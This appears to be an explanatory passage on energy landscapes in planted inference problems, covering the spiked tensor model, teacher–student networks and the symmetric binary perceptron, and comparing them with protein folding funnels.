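The spiked tensor model has many traps, though descent can be slow without them. Ros, Ben Arous and colleagues (2018), in *Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models*, calculated how the arrangement of minima changes as the planted term grows. They combined three-spin noise with planted terms of different powers and found that the change depends on how the planted term behaves at the equator, where most minima of the noise lie. The table lists the strengths of their planted terms converted to λ.

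| Planted energy | Pull at a random start (N = 10,000), as a share of the pull at the answer | The lowest minimum leaves the equator | Minima near the equator |
|---|---|---|---|
| −λNm | 100% | As soon as λ is above 0 | The whole band moves towards the answer, and one minimum remains above λ = 1.73 |
| −λNm² | 1% | Gradually, from λ = 0.52 | They survive for a while and disappear at a larger λ |
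| −λNm³ | 0.01% | In a jump, at λ = 1.21 | Some remain at every fixed λ |

The term m³ has neither slope nor curvature at the equator, so it doesn't change the minima there. A Hopfield network with one stored pattern has a quadratic planted energy, −(N/2)m², which is why it can recall the pattern from almost any starting state.

In 2019 Stefano Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found a range of settings in which gradient descent reaches the planted answer although exponentially many bad minima remain. In the problem they studied, the learner receives a noisy matrix and a noisy tensor built from the same answer, so the planted energy contains both m² and mᵖ. Descent first reaches saddles that have a strongly downhill direction towards the answer, then follows that direction. In related work they found that descent could also become extremely slow in settings where no bad minima remained.

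A short calculation for three-spin noise with the planted energy −λNm² shows how this can happen:

- At the equator the planted term has no slope, so the stationary points of the noise stay in place. It does add a curvature of −2λ in the direction of the answer.
- A quench from a random start stops at the threshold energy, where the curvatures of the noise run from 0 to 9.8.
- One special direction stands out from a random matrix only if its strength exceeds a quarter of the width of that range, here 2.45. Bonnaire and colleagues discuss this effect, called the BBP transition, in their lecture notes.
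- The points at the threshold therefore gain a downhill direction towards the answer when λ exceeds about 1.22.
- Deeper minima have larger curvatures and withstand more. The deepest ones become saddles only at λ of about 1.45.

Between 1.22 and 1.45, the equator still has exponentially many minima, but a system descending from a random start should first meet the unstable points above them. A count of bad minima overstates the difficulty if descent rarely reaches their depth. This escape is impossible with a planted m³ term alone, because the term adds no curvature at the equator.

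### Teachers and students

The natural way to plant a solution in a neural network is to have a teacher network label the data that a student network learns from. The poor minima that Huang and colleagues found exist even when the data contain no noise, because the student's other units compensate for the wrong ones. Each extra wrong unit requires more compensation, and too many make the arrangement unstable, so only certain numbers of wrong units give a minimum.

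The bead chain of Miller and Wales was also far from a perfect funnel, even when only its native contacts attracted. In both cases the planted solution fits perfectly, and the difficulty lies in how the parts must move to reach it.

To track the student's progress with 17 student and 17 teacher units, Huang and colleagues need all 289 overlaps between the two sets, as well as those among the student's own units. The student's units can match the teacher's in 17! (about 3.6 × 10¹⁴) different orders, all equally correct. When two student units move towards the same teacher unit, each move fits some of these orders, but no order fits both.

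### Solutions without a planted answer

Many learning tasks have a great number of acceptable solutions and no special one. The symmetric binary perceptron is a single artificial neuron with N weights, each +1 or −1. The data are M random patterns, and a list of weights x solves the task if, for every pattern ξ,

|ξ·x| ≤ κ√N.

The loss is the number of patterns that violate this limit. A random list meets the limit for each pattern with probability P, the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies between −κ and κ, so the average number of solutions is 2^N × P^M. With κ = 1 and M = N = 100, P is 0.68, and the average is about 3 × 10¹³ solutions among the 10³⁰ possible lists. If M = N, solutions exist only when κ is above about 0.67.

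Nearly all of these solutions are isolated. In a typical solution, many patterns sit just inside the limit, and flipping a single weight pushes some of them over it. With 10,000 weights, 10,000 patterns and κ = 1, one flip violates roughly 57 conditions. The next solution is far away, so a search that changes a few weights at a time cannot reach it. Yet practical algorithms solve the task over a range of settings.

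Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, explains the difference by counting paths of solutions instead of single solutions. Each solution on a path is very close to the next. Such paths exist only if κ is above a threshold, or equivalently if there are few enough patterns per weight, and Barbier identifies this range with the settings where training is easy. Only a tiny minority of solutions lie on these paths, but local algorithms can reach them. These solutions become more robust and closer to one another as the task gets harder.

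Barbier relaxed an earlier assumption that each solution on a path depends only on its immediate neighbours. That assumption had excluded the most numerous paths. The new calculation is still a statistical physics approximation for very large networks and random patterns. The task contains no rule to learn, so the calculation cannot show which solutions would work on new data.

Negri, Tiana and Zecchina (2021) applied part of this reasoning to proteins in *The native state of natural proteins optimises local entropy*. Local entropy, a measure from the study of neural networks, favours wide low regions over deep but narrow ones. They used it to describe native states in lattice chains and all-atom models, and gave a proof of concept that states with high local entropy can be more stable and fold faster. The idea is compatible with minimal frustration, since a deep state surrounded by others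 that share its contacts usually has high local entropy.

### How closely the match holds

In both planted problems and proteins, a configuration that partly matches the solution has part of the solution's energy depth. In the theory of Plotkin, Wang and Wolynes, a protein shape with a fraction Q of the native contacts has a fraction Q of the native state's depth. In the spiked tensor model of order p, a configuration whose overlap with the planted signal is m has a fraction mᵖ of the signal's depth.

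The starting points are very different, however. If p = 3, a random configuration of 10,000 numbers gets about one millionth of the full depth. The disordered compact shapes of Socci and colleagues' lattice chain had about 7 of 28 native contacts, so by the linear rule they got a quarter. A collapsed chain is already partly down its funnel, and a real protein is also too small for the infinite-N limit to describe it well.

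| In a protein | In a planted problem | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Native state | The planted answer, or the teacher's weights | Noise shifts the lowest minimum away from the answer, and a teacher network has many equivalent copies |
| Depth of the native state, δE | λN | Evolution sets the depth in a protein, while more data increases it in a learning problem |
| Roughness, ΔE | √N, the standard deviation of the noise energy | A noiseless teacher–student problem still has bad minima, so this number does not measure them |
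| Stability gap | The distance from the minimum near the answer to the lowest unrelated minimum | For p of 3 or more, a gap identifies the answer but does not lead descent to it |
| T_f/T_g | The same ratio in the planted random energy model, or λ divided by its identification threshold at zero temperature | Among lattice chains a higher ratio went with faster folding, but in the planted random energy model it does not shorten the search |
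| Fraction of native contacts, Q | Overlap, m | One number is enough for a single planted list but not for a network with many units |

Planted problems with pairwise interactions come closest to the folding funnel, because the pull toward the planted solution grows in proportion to the overlap and can overcome entropy near the equator. *Proteinlike behavior of a spin system* examined a magnet of this kind, gradually raising the share of antiferromagnetic bonds to turn a ferromagnet into a spin glass. The magnet behaved most like a protein near the transition between the two, both in the stability of its lowest state and in how easily one can design interactions that produce that state. The paper notes that spin systems do not fold, and that only their search for the lowest state is analogous to folding.
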